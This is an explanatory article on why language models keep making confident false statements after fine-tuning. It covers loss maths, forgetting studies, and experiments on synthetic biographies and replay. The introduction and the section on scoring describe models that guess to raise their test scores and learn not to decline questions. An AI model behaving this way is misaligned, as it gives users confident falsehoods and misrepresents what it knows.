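# Why hallucinations persist after fine-tuning

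## What it means for a model to hallucinate after fine-tuning

A hallucination is a false statement that a large language model presents as fact, such as an invented date of birth, a court case that never took place, or the wrong capital for a country. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and acquires most of the facts it can later reproduce. Fine-tuning then turns it into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Hallucinations persist after this second stage, and some kinds of fine-tuning make them more frequent. Some researchers look for the cause in how a training step on one answer changes the model's other answers. Others point to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", because guessing then raises a model's expected score.

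Definitions of hallucination differ in breadth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), also counts text that external evidence doesn't support, so a true statement can qualify if it wasn't in the source document. The survey separates factuality errors, where the output conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, where it departs from the user's instructions or a supplied text, as when a summary alters what the original says. Research on fine-tuning and stored facts deals with factuality, mostly using short questions that have one checkable answer.

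### Probabilities, losses and distances

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Kalai and colleagues give the example of an invented person, Mia Holdner, whose birthday is 1 April. Suppose a model is asked "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" and only three tokens could begin its response: "April", "June" and "I", as in "I don't know". Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give these tokens probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A system that always picks the most likely token will answer "April", while one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will answer "June" about a quarter of the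 time, even though what the model has stored is the same in both cases.

Pre-training adjusts the model's internal weights so that the tokens which actually come next in a huge body of text become more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the response the model should give. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the target:

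$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the response before token $t$. With the probabilities above, and counting only the first token, a target that begins with "April" has a loss of 0.41 and a target that begins with "I" has a loss of 2.41. An improbable target therefore has a large loss, whatever the reason for its improbability.

This formula works the same way whether the target "1 April" is true or false, and whether the model already produces it reliably or the association is new to it. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of the other possible responses to that prompt, including "I don't know". Because all prompts share the same weights, a training step that fits Holdner's birthday can also change the answers to questions that aren't in the training set.

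To put a number on such shifts, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities at two points in training. For an earlier distribution $p$ and a later one $q$ over the same tokens it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions match and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Suppose that fine-tuning on other people's birthdays moves the three probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to 30%, 65% and 5%. The divergence from the earlier to the later distribution is about 0.35, and in the opposite direction it is about 0.38. Because the order of the two distributions matters, KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

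The most likely answer can change even when the divergence is small. If a model assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two dates and those probabilities swap, the divergence is below 0.001, but the most likely date is now different. A much larger shift can leave the answer unchanged. For example, a model's confidence in the correct date can fall from 95% to 60%, and that date will still be its most likely answer.

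### Three meanings of persistence

"Hallucinations persist after fine-tuning" can describe three situations, and Holdner's birthday can serve for each of them.

A false answer may be left over from pre-training. If a person's birthday appeared only once in the training text, or never, a model can't work it out from patterns in the rest of the text. The base model spreads its probability over many dates, and fine-tuning on other material doesn't supply the right one, so the finished model still gives a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical account that predicts such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. They asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

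The model may instead have had the fact and lost it. Before fine-tuning, it answered "1 April" under every wording of the question that the researchers tried, but after fine-tuning on several thousand other facts, it answers "June". This is factual forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" only in this sense, to mean an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and explicitly distinguishes it from errors that come from gaps in pre-training.

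Fine-tuning may also teach a model the habit of answering. In this case, the model never knew Holdner's birthday, but before fine-tuning it gave some probability to declining to answer. The fine-tuning set then paired thousands of questions with confident answers, including some questions the model had no knowledge about. From these, the model learned to follow a question about a birthday with a date, and the probability of "I don't know" fell. The model can therefore give more false answers even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

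One response is rarely enough to tell whether an error is left over from before fine-tuning or reflects a habit learned during it. DeepSeek-V3 had already been fine-tuned when Kalai and colleagues questioned it, and the three dates it gave could be either, because it apparently lacked the fact but answered even though the prompt invited it not to. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning, or compare two fine-tuned versions that differ only in how often their training responses decline to answer.

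The three kinds of error can also change independently. Suppose a base model can answer 300 of 1,000 test questions and declines most of the rest. If fine-tuning makes it forget 15% of the facts it had, that adds at most 45 false answers. If the same fine-tuning also stops it from declining, it can give several hundred more false answers to the other 700 questions, and an experiment that tested only the 300 would miss them all. Likewise, a method that protects every stored fact may not stop the model from inventing birthdays, and a method that teaches it to decline may stop the inventions without restoring any forgotten dates.

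### How researchers count false answers

Most of the evidence comes from closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, without a search engine or a supplied document. To detect forgetting, researchers identify facts the model gets right under repeated testing and keep some of them out of the fine-tuning data. They then track accuracy on those held-out facts during fine-tuning to measure how much of the old knowledge the model can still produce.

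The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. They fine-tuned several small open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 8,000 questions whose answers the model knew and 8,000 whose answers it did not. The questions covered simple relations taken from Wikipedia, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy on the known facts in the training set mostly reflects whether the model has learned the question-and-answer format, while accuracy on the unknown facts measures new learning. Only accuracy on known facts held out of training measures forgetting. The model mastered the format in the first one or two passes through the data, when accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that figure fell by about 15 percentage points. It stayed stable in a comparison run without any unknown facts, so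 the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

This design isolates forgetting well but doesn't cover the other two meanings. Every held-out question is about something the model once answered reliably, so the result doesn't show what the model does when it has no knowledge at all. Accuracy also counts a refusal as an error, although a refusal is not a false statement. That probably matters little here, since all the training responses were answers, but it would matter a lot for a model that had learned to decline.

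Tests of finished models therefore sort responses into correct, wrong and declined. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses such a scheme. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 60.1% of a set of difficult questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test run by an independent firm that compares AI models, covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering and yields three figures:

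- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, that is, wrong answers, partial answers and refusals together.
- The net score adds for correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and leaves refusals at zero. It runs from −100 to 100, and at zero a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

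These figures can point in different directions. Below are three imaginary models facing the same 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
| After it learns to guess | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| After it learns 20 more facts | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |

The model that has learned to guess attempts 35 questions it used to decline, getting 10 right and 25 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but its false answers more than double. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would show an improvement. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing a model that signals its uncertainty correctly with one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher wherever a refusal gets no credit.

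The model in the bottom row of the table gives as many false answers as the starting model, 20 in 100, and answers 50% more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is nevertheless higher, at 50% rather than 33%, because it correctly answers questions that the starting model refused, and correct answers are not counted in the denominator. The rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. Working out how many false statements a user will meet also requires the model's accuracy.

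### Published figures for models of 2026

Current models still differ widely in how they balance knowledge against caution. In the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, which implies wrong answers to roughly 22 questions in 100, or about two thirds of those it did not get right. Earlier in 2026, on the previous question set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57% but only third on net score, with 20, which implies about 37 wrong answers in 100. When the test started in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). That is much higher than 4%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.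 Developers use other measures in their own reports, known as system cards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declines closed-book questions less often than its predecessor Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by a margin within the error bars. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI re-ran ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and checked whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not represent ordinary use, since the selection favours cases where earlier models had failed. All these comparisons are between finished models,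 so they cannot show whether a model gets a fact wrong because it never learned it or because fine-tuning overwrote it.

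## Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, shaped much of the later work on fine-tuning and stored facts. The researchers sorted questions by how reliably the pre-trained version of PaLM 2-M, a Google language model, could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of it on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The copies learned the unfamiliar facts slowly. As they learned them, they gave more wrong answers to other questions, including many that the original model could answer reliably.

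### Sorting facts by repeated testing

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a closed-book set built from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. A Wikidata entry consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Toledo District, capital, Punta Gorda), and a template turns this into "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Gekhman and colleagues used different facts from the same twelve relations for training and testing, and kept seven other relations for a separate test.

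Whether a pre-trained model answers a question correctly depends partly on the solved examples that come before it in the prompt. The sorting procedure, called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), therefore asks each question many times. It uses ten prompts, each with four different solved examples. For every prompt it takes the model's most likely answer once and then draws 16 more answers at random, using a temperature of 0.5. Temperature $T$ is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax:

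$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. In the Mia Holdner example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each question has 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones, and these determine which of four categories it belongs to.

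| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

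Toledo District is in Belize, and PaLM 2-M sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital, as its answer. If the greedy answer is "Punta Gorda" under seven of the ten prompts and "Belmopan" under the other three, the share of correct greedy answers is 0.7, and the fact counts as MaybeKnown. With ten correct greedy answers, it would be HighlyKnown. If all ten greedy answers were "Belmopan" but 3 of the 160 sampled answers were "Punta Gorda", it would be WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if "Punta Gorda" never appeared in any of the 170 answers.

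"Unknown" therefore means that the model never answered correctly in a limited number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each sampled attempt would still miss all 160 about one time in five, if the attempts were independent. An answer must also match the reference, so "Minnesota" would count as wrong for Benedict, although the reference answer, Hubbard County, is in Minnesota. Even so, the model can hardly ever produce the facts in this category. After fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts alone, which taught it the format of the task, it answered only 0.6% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

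### What happened as the model learned new facts

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples in it, filling the rest with facts from the other three categories. They measured the models' accuracy twice, first when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when the models reproduced every answer in their training data.

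Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, and it fell much further after 50 passes than at the early stopping point. Because the training set had a fixed size, more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones, which could also have lowered accuracy. To test this, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. At the early stopping point, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained only on known facts had lost little accuracy, but those trained on the full sets did worse, and the gap grew with the number of Unknown examples.

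Training only to the early point was harmless because the models had barely begun to learn the new facts by then. In a run with half known and half Unknown examples, accuracy on the development set peaked when the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones.

To estimate how much each kind of example contributed, Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every pass in every run, together with the number of known and Unknown training examples that the model had fitted by then. They described these points with a linear equation, in which $|D|$ is the size of the training set and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of fitted examples:

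$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

The equation's first number is the accuracy, in percent, that it predicts when the model has fitted none of the examples. For a set of 10,000 examples, accuracy is 0.73 points higher for each further 1,000 known examples fitted and 0.83 points lower for each further 1,000 Unknown ones. If the set is half known and half Unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has fitted everything. These models were not trained to decline questions, so each lost point of accuracy means roughly one more false answer per hundred questions.

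The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). On the seven relations that were absent from training, the coefficients had the same signs but were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0 with a starting value of 36.2. For these relations, the equation predicts 39.4% accuracy when a model fits a training set of only Known facts, and 33.2% when it fits one of only Unknown facts. A model that learns where unfamiliar places are can therefore also make more errors about who founded a company.

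### Early stopping and filtering

Two remedies follow from these results. One is to stop training when development accuracy peaks, before the model has fitted most of the Unknown examples. The other is to use SLiCK to identify and remove the Unknown examples before training, which makes the number of passes over the data matter much less.

Early stopping needs only a development set and saves computing time. However, someone has to choose the right moment to stop, and the development questions have to resemble the ones that matter to users. A team that watched only training accuracy would see it keep rising and have no reason to stop.

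Filtering removes this dependence on timing but takes more computation. SLiCK needs 170 answers for every question, or 1.7 million for a set of 10,000, and the resulting sorting is valid only for the model that produced the answers. It also needs questions with short answers that a program can check. A typical fine-tuning response is at least a paragraph long and may combine several facts the model knows with one it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues did not test filtering on such responses.

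With either method, the model does not learn most of the new facts. This matters little when fine-tuning is meant to teach a format or style. But neither method helps a hospital that wants a model to learn its current drug protocols, because filtering removes the examples that teach them.

### Why the best-known facts were not the best training data

If unfamiliar facts do harm, a training set of only HighlyKnown facts might be the safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on one category at a time, and on a "natural" set that kept the proportions of the original data. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown subset.

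| Training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

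Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result. Training on HighlyKnown examples preserved accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions just as well, but at the early stopping point the model answered only 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown examples. The model can improve on MaybeKnown facts without learning anything new, because it already produces them under some prompts but not others. HighlyKnown examples leave little room for improvement because their answers are already probable and their loss is close to zero.

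A filter should therefore keep the facts the model is uncertain about. Choosing a cut-off is complicated by the WeaklyKnown facts, which are not Unknown but still reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by more than 20 points after 50 passes. The natural mixture, with its Unknown examples left in, matched the MaybeKnown set when training stopped early and was 1.4 points behind after 50 passes. Sorting the facts might not be worthwhile for a team that can stop training at the right time.

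### What the experiment does and doesn't establish

Gekhman and colleagues chose the share of Unknown examples themselves, and their reduced sets show that long training alone does not produce the loss, so fitting the Unknown examples probably caused the extra errors in PaLM 2-M. The errors cannot all be left over from pre-training, because accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, and the original model had those facts.

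The experiment doesn't show how the Unknown examples cause the errors. These examples differ from known ones in other ways besides being new to the model. The model gives their answers low probability, so their losses are large and they keep changing the weights after the known examples have almost stopped. They may also involve more obscure names, or questions with several defensible answers, such as a question about Benedict, the name of more than one American town. The linear equation can't separate these possibilities. Within a run, the number of fitted Unknown examples rises with each pass along with everything else that training changes, so a good fit is compatible with any cause that grows at a similar rate.

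Several mechanisms would produce the same decline. New facts might overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way. The training might teach the model to guess, but testing this requires letting models say they don't know. Recently learned answers might also become more likely in every context. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which the tokens of newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Guessing can't by itself explain the damage to HighlyKnown questions, since a model that still ranked the right answer first would give it. A wrong answer to such a question could mean that the fact is gone from the weights, or only that the model now ranks another answer higher.

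According to the abstract of the 2024 study, its results support the view that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently. The slow learning of Unknown facts and the success of MaybeKnown examples both fit this view. Saying that fine-tuning can't add facts would be too strong, since PaLM 2-M eventually reproduced all of its Unknown training answers.

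The 2024 experiments used only one model, PaLM 2-M. Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and found the same decline. They dropped the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, which makes forgetting easier to measure cleanly but removes the category that had made the best training data. Gekhman is a co-author of both studies, so the second is not fully independent. It does show that the link between learning new facts and losing old ones is not limited to PaLM 2-M, though the size of the loss varies with the model, the data and the length of training.

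### Training examples that models never learn

In the 2024 study, the model fit every example after 50 passes through the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning is often much shorter and leaves some examples unlearned. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own training data after the loss had stopped falling. Across ten datasets, the models had failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

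Xue and colleagues used a multiple-choice test, with the original response as the correct option alongside plausible wrong ones. They ran the model five times on each example and counted the example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in less than 20% of runs, which means never. This standard is lenient because many examples on which the model was guessing would pass as learned. With four options, as in their illustration, a model choosing at random would be right at least once in five runs about 76% of the time. The standard may also be harsh on some examples, because a model can fail to pick the right answer from a list even when it would have written that answer if asked directly.

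They then sorted unlearned examples by likely cause:

- In 18.7% of cases the pre-trained model lacked the knowledge that the example depended on.
- Training that came later in the sequence had overwritten 17.4%.
- Another 14.6% needed more training than they had received.
- Contradictions within the fine-tuning data accounted for 14.1%.
- The remaining category, with 13.2%, consisted of conflicts between the example and what the model had learned in pre-training.

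These shares add up to 78%, leaving more than a fifth of the cases unexplained. The overwritten examples show that some examples counted as unlearned at the end of training had been learned earlier and then lost. On summarisation data, the first tenth of the training sequence had the lowest scores. When the researchers shuffled the data and repeated examples from any dataset whose accuracy was dropping, that tenth's score for overlap with the reference summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

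More passes over the training data did little to teach the model facts it lacked. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, going from 2 passes to 10 raised the share of these items that the model learned from 65.3% to 66.8%. Gains on the other three datasets were similar. This seems to conflict with the perfect fit in the 2024 experiment, but the studies differ in the number of passes, the kind of response and how they test learning, and ten passes may be too few.

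Xue and colleagues had more success with continued pre-training, in which the model reads further running text before fine-tuning. They collected about 20 documents on each entity the model didn't know, avoided the wording of the training examples, and mixed this material with four times as much general text. After fine-tuning, the model scored 82.1% on MedQA. Continued pre-training lowered the scores of OLMo2-7B, an open model, on all six general benchmarks they report, with drops ranging from 1.2% on a reasoning test to 8.1% on a multilingual one. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell by 4.3%. They suggest that the drop reflects a period of adjustment that may be temporary, but they give no later measurements that show a recovery.

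In the same work, Xue and colleagues roughly estimated how often fine-tuning data contains new facts. They searched OLMo2's pre-training text for passages related to 35,000 training items and had a GPT model judge whether the passages contained the knowledge in each item. The model found no match for 19.3% of all items and 27.4% of those about professional knowledge. These figures may be too high because the search covered only the most relevant passages, not the whole corpus. They still suggest that a filter like SLiCK could remove a substantial part of an ordinary dataset, especially in specialist fields.

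If the aim is to teach the model a fact, leaving that example unlearned is a failure. In the 2024 experiment, though, Unknown examples did almost no damage until the model fitted them, so a method that gets a model to learn more of its fine-tuning examples could also do more damage to what it already knew. Xue and colleagues did not test whether learning the remaining examples made their models lose facts they could produce before.

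## How facts and false answers are learned together in synthetic biographies

Web text may contain a given fact hundreds of times, once or never, which makes it hard to tell why a model trained on it gets that fact wrong. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models began to give confident false answers about people absent from their training data at the same time as they began to recall facts about the people in it. Further training on new people then damaged the models' recall of the old facts well before they had learned the new ones.

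### The biographies and the recall task

Each invented person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program picks every attribute at random, choosing from 800 cities, 200 universities and 100 majors, for example. The name and the other attributes give no clue to any value, so a model can reliably state someone's major only if it has learned that fact about them.

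A large language model wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute, one of which yields "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The researchers checked by hand that the name always comes before the value. For each person, they used 20 templates per attribute in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail the test. They also shuffled the order of the sentences in every biography.

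By the time the model reaches the value in a sentence, it has read the person's name and the words that indicate which attribute is coming. Predicting the value's tokens therefore tests recall without any question-and-answer training. The main measure is the average loss on the six values. A separate accuracy measure counts a value as correct only if the model predicts all its tokens correctly.

To separate knowledge of individuals from general statistics, Zucchet and colleagues calculated the lowest loss that a model could reach without knowing anything about any particular person. Such a model would give each of the 100 majors a probability of 1%, for a loss of $\log 100$, or 4.6. If attribute $k$ has $n_k$ possible values, the average over all six attributes is

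$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\log n_k$$

This no-knowledge baseline is about 6.8 with the lists used here. If the model's loss on people from the training data is lower than that, it has learned something about them as individuals.

### Three phases of learning

The main model was a transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, with eight layers and 44 million parameters. It trained for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people. Each step used 128 biographies, so training covered about 32 different biographies of each person.

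In a very short first phase, the loss fell to the baseline. The model had learned which kinds of value follow which phrases, but its predictions did not yet depend on who the sentence was about. In the second phase, the loss stayed there for thousands of steps. In the third, the model began to link names to values, and accuracy rose from near zero.

The plateau was longer when there were more people to learn. The curve the researchers fitted to their results has it ending after $0.43\,N^{0.81}$ steps for $N$ people, which is about 3,400 steps for 64,000 people and 5,900 for 128,000. With 64,000 people, the model has been trained on roughly seven biographies of each by then. This growth supports a statistical explanation of the plateau, in which a model needs several biographies of the same person to detect that the values belong to that person. The three phases also appeared in models of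 up to 400 million parameters and in a design that replaces attention with recurrence. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a similar staged pattern in a simpler task, learning to link source items to targets.

### What changes during the plateau

The model's attention changes during the plateau, even though the loss hardly moves. Attention lets a transformer draw information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. Earlier research describes factual recall in three steps. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, then work like a lookup table that maps the name to the person's attributes. Late attention layers carry the required attribute to the position where the model has to predict it.

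Zucchet and colleagues argue that learning stalls until this last link exists. Without it, the correction from a wrong prediction spreads over words that don't identify the person, and little of it reaches the name. To test this, they saved copies of a model at various stages of training, then trained a new model from the same initial weights but made it use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies. The new model learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns from after it.

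Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended more to the words indicating the attribute type than to the name, which is enough to learn general statistics but slows learning of individual facts. Attention to the name then increased throughout the plateau. The swapping experiment is good evidence that useful attention patterns form during the plateau. The evidence that these patterns make up the specific recall circuit is weaker, because it rests on a correlation with attention to the name.

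### Uneven data and a warm-up

In the main experiment, every person appeared equally often. Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people rarely, and a moderate imbalance like this shortened the plateau. The $i$-th person appeared with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone is equally common, while at $\alpha = 0.6$ the most common person appears about 63 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. The most frequent people appear often enough for the model to develop its recall circuit early, and it can then use the same circuit for everyone else. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) also found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition can greatly speed up the formation of attention patterns that focus on a few tokens.

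The disadvantage is that the model then learns about the rare people slowly, because they seldom appear in its training data. A warm-up schedule avoids much of this delay by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. With this schedule, a model trained on 128,000 people reached 94.92% accuracy. For comparison, a model trained on only 83,000 of them scored 97.72% on that group, equivalent to 63.26% of the full population.

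A warm-up therefore lets a model learn more facts with the same amount of training, which should reduce errors about people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues did not test whether a warm-up makes models less confident about people who are not in the data.

### Confident answers about people the model never met

For this question, the researchers tested their main model on 16,000 people who had not appeared in training. A stranger's attributes are random, so the best prediction is an even spread over all possible values, which gives the baseline loss. If $u$ is the even spread and $q$ is what the model predicts, the expected loss for one attribute with $n$ possible values is

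$$\log n + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Any loss above the baseline therefore measures unjustified confidence. If a model assigns 80% probability to one major and divides the rest evenly among the other 99, its expected loss on strangers is about 6.1 instead of 4.6, and its top answer is wrong 99 times in 100.

The loss on strangers rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, as the model started to recall facts about the people in its training data. During the plateau, it had in effect treated everyone as a stranger. Once its predictions depended on the name, it also gave specific answers for unfamiliar names. This is consistent with a lookup table that returns something for every key, although the experiment did not establish which people in the training data influence the answer for a given stranger.

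The lack of new people in the training data probably doesn't fully explain this result. After the first few passes, every biography is about someone the model has already seen, so nothing in training penalises confident answers about unfamiliar people. But when Zucchet and colleagues progressively increased the population during training, the measurements hardly changed.

The model was less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it. On average, its most likely token had a lower probability and its predictions had higher entropy, meaning that they were spread more widely over the possible tokens. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that confidence could help to detect hallucinations "to some extent". But they compared only group averages and did not test how often a confidence cut-off would misclassify individual answers. The averages also include the later tokens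 of each value, which are often easy to predict from the first, even when the value is wrong.

The usefulness of a cut-off would also depend on how many questions are about strangers. Suppose that 90% of answers about known people and 30% of answers about strangers pass it, and that all the answers about known people are right. A quarter of the answers that pass will be false if half of the questions are about strangers, and three quarters will be false if 90% are. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the gap in confidence may also shrink when a network of fixed size stores more people, because their names become harder to tell apart.

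### Fine-tuning on new people

These false answers arise before any fine-tuning. To see what fine-tuning adds, the researchers took the model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and continued training it on similar biographies of between 1,000 and 16,000 new people. Its performance on the old people collapsed over about a hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model did learn the facts about the new people with longer training.

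The loss on people from the earlier biographies rose to near the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy did not fall to zero, so some of the old facts remained. A few confident errors can raise the average loss a lot even if the model still gets other values right. In some runs, performance on these people later partly recovered without further training on their biographies.

Fine-tuning caused no such collapse in a comparison run that used people already in the training data. The researchers first trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model recalled the values for these celebrities well but got only about 50% right for the other 120,000 people. Fine-tuning on those rarer people raised this figure to nearly 70%. The model improved on facts it had already partly learned, as PaLM 2-M did with MaybeKnown facts.

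Most of the damage here came before the model had learned the new facts, whereas in PaLM 2-M it grew as the model fitted the Unknown examples. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the early damage to the model's confident wrong predictions about the new people, which take many steps to correct while the old facts deteriorate. A lack of familiar examples can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because PaLM 2-M kept nearly all its HighlyKnown facts at the early stopping point even when it trained on Unknown facts alone. The models also differed greatly in size and in how they had learned their facts, and no experiment has separated these factors.

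### Where the damage occurs

The attention patterns that retrieve facts changed very little during fine-tuning on new people, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning harms recall by disrupting them. It might instead change the feed-forward layers that store the facts. To test this, the researchers built a much simpler network with one feed-forward hidden layer and no attention. It learned 8,192 random pairs of keys and values, then trained on new pairs. Its recall of the old pairs deteriorated in the same way, so the effect does not require attention.

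This makes the feed-forward layers the most likely location, but the evidence is indirect. Stable attention patterns show that the model still attends to the same tokens, but the information it draws from them may have changed. A more direct test would be to restore the old feed-forward weights and see whether the old answers return.

A similar experiment also suggests that such a rapid collapse may not destroy the facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions about a new set of invented people, and its accuracy on the old set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Even after the new training had ended, briefly retraining the model on half of the old set brought its accuracy on the other half back to 96%. Zucchet and colleagues did not run this recovery test, so their term "corrupted"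 describes the model's answers, and the facts may still be partly intact.

### Replaying old biographies

One remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. When training on 4,000 new people, Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each of the 64,000 original people appeared relative to each new one. At the lowest setting, each original person appeared 1/32 as often, but a third of the biographies were still about original people because there were 16 times as many of them. At the highest setting, each appeared twice as often as each new person, and their biographies made up 97% of the data.

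Replay did not prevent the initial rise in loss, but it reduced the final damage and helped the model recover. Its effect on accuracy seems to have been larger than the researchers suggest when they call it a partial remedy. Judging by the scale of their plots, accuracy on the old people stayed at roughly 94% or more with replay, whereas the plots without replay span 0 to 100%. The drawbacks are that much of the training repeats biographies the model has already learned and that a developer needs access to suitable old data.

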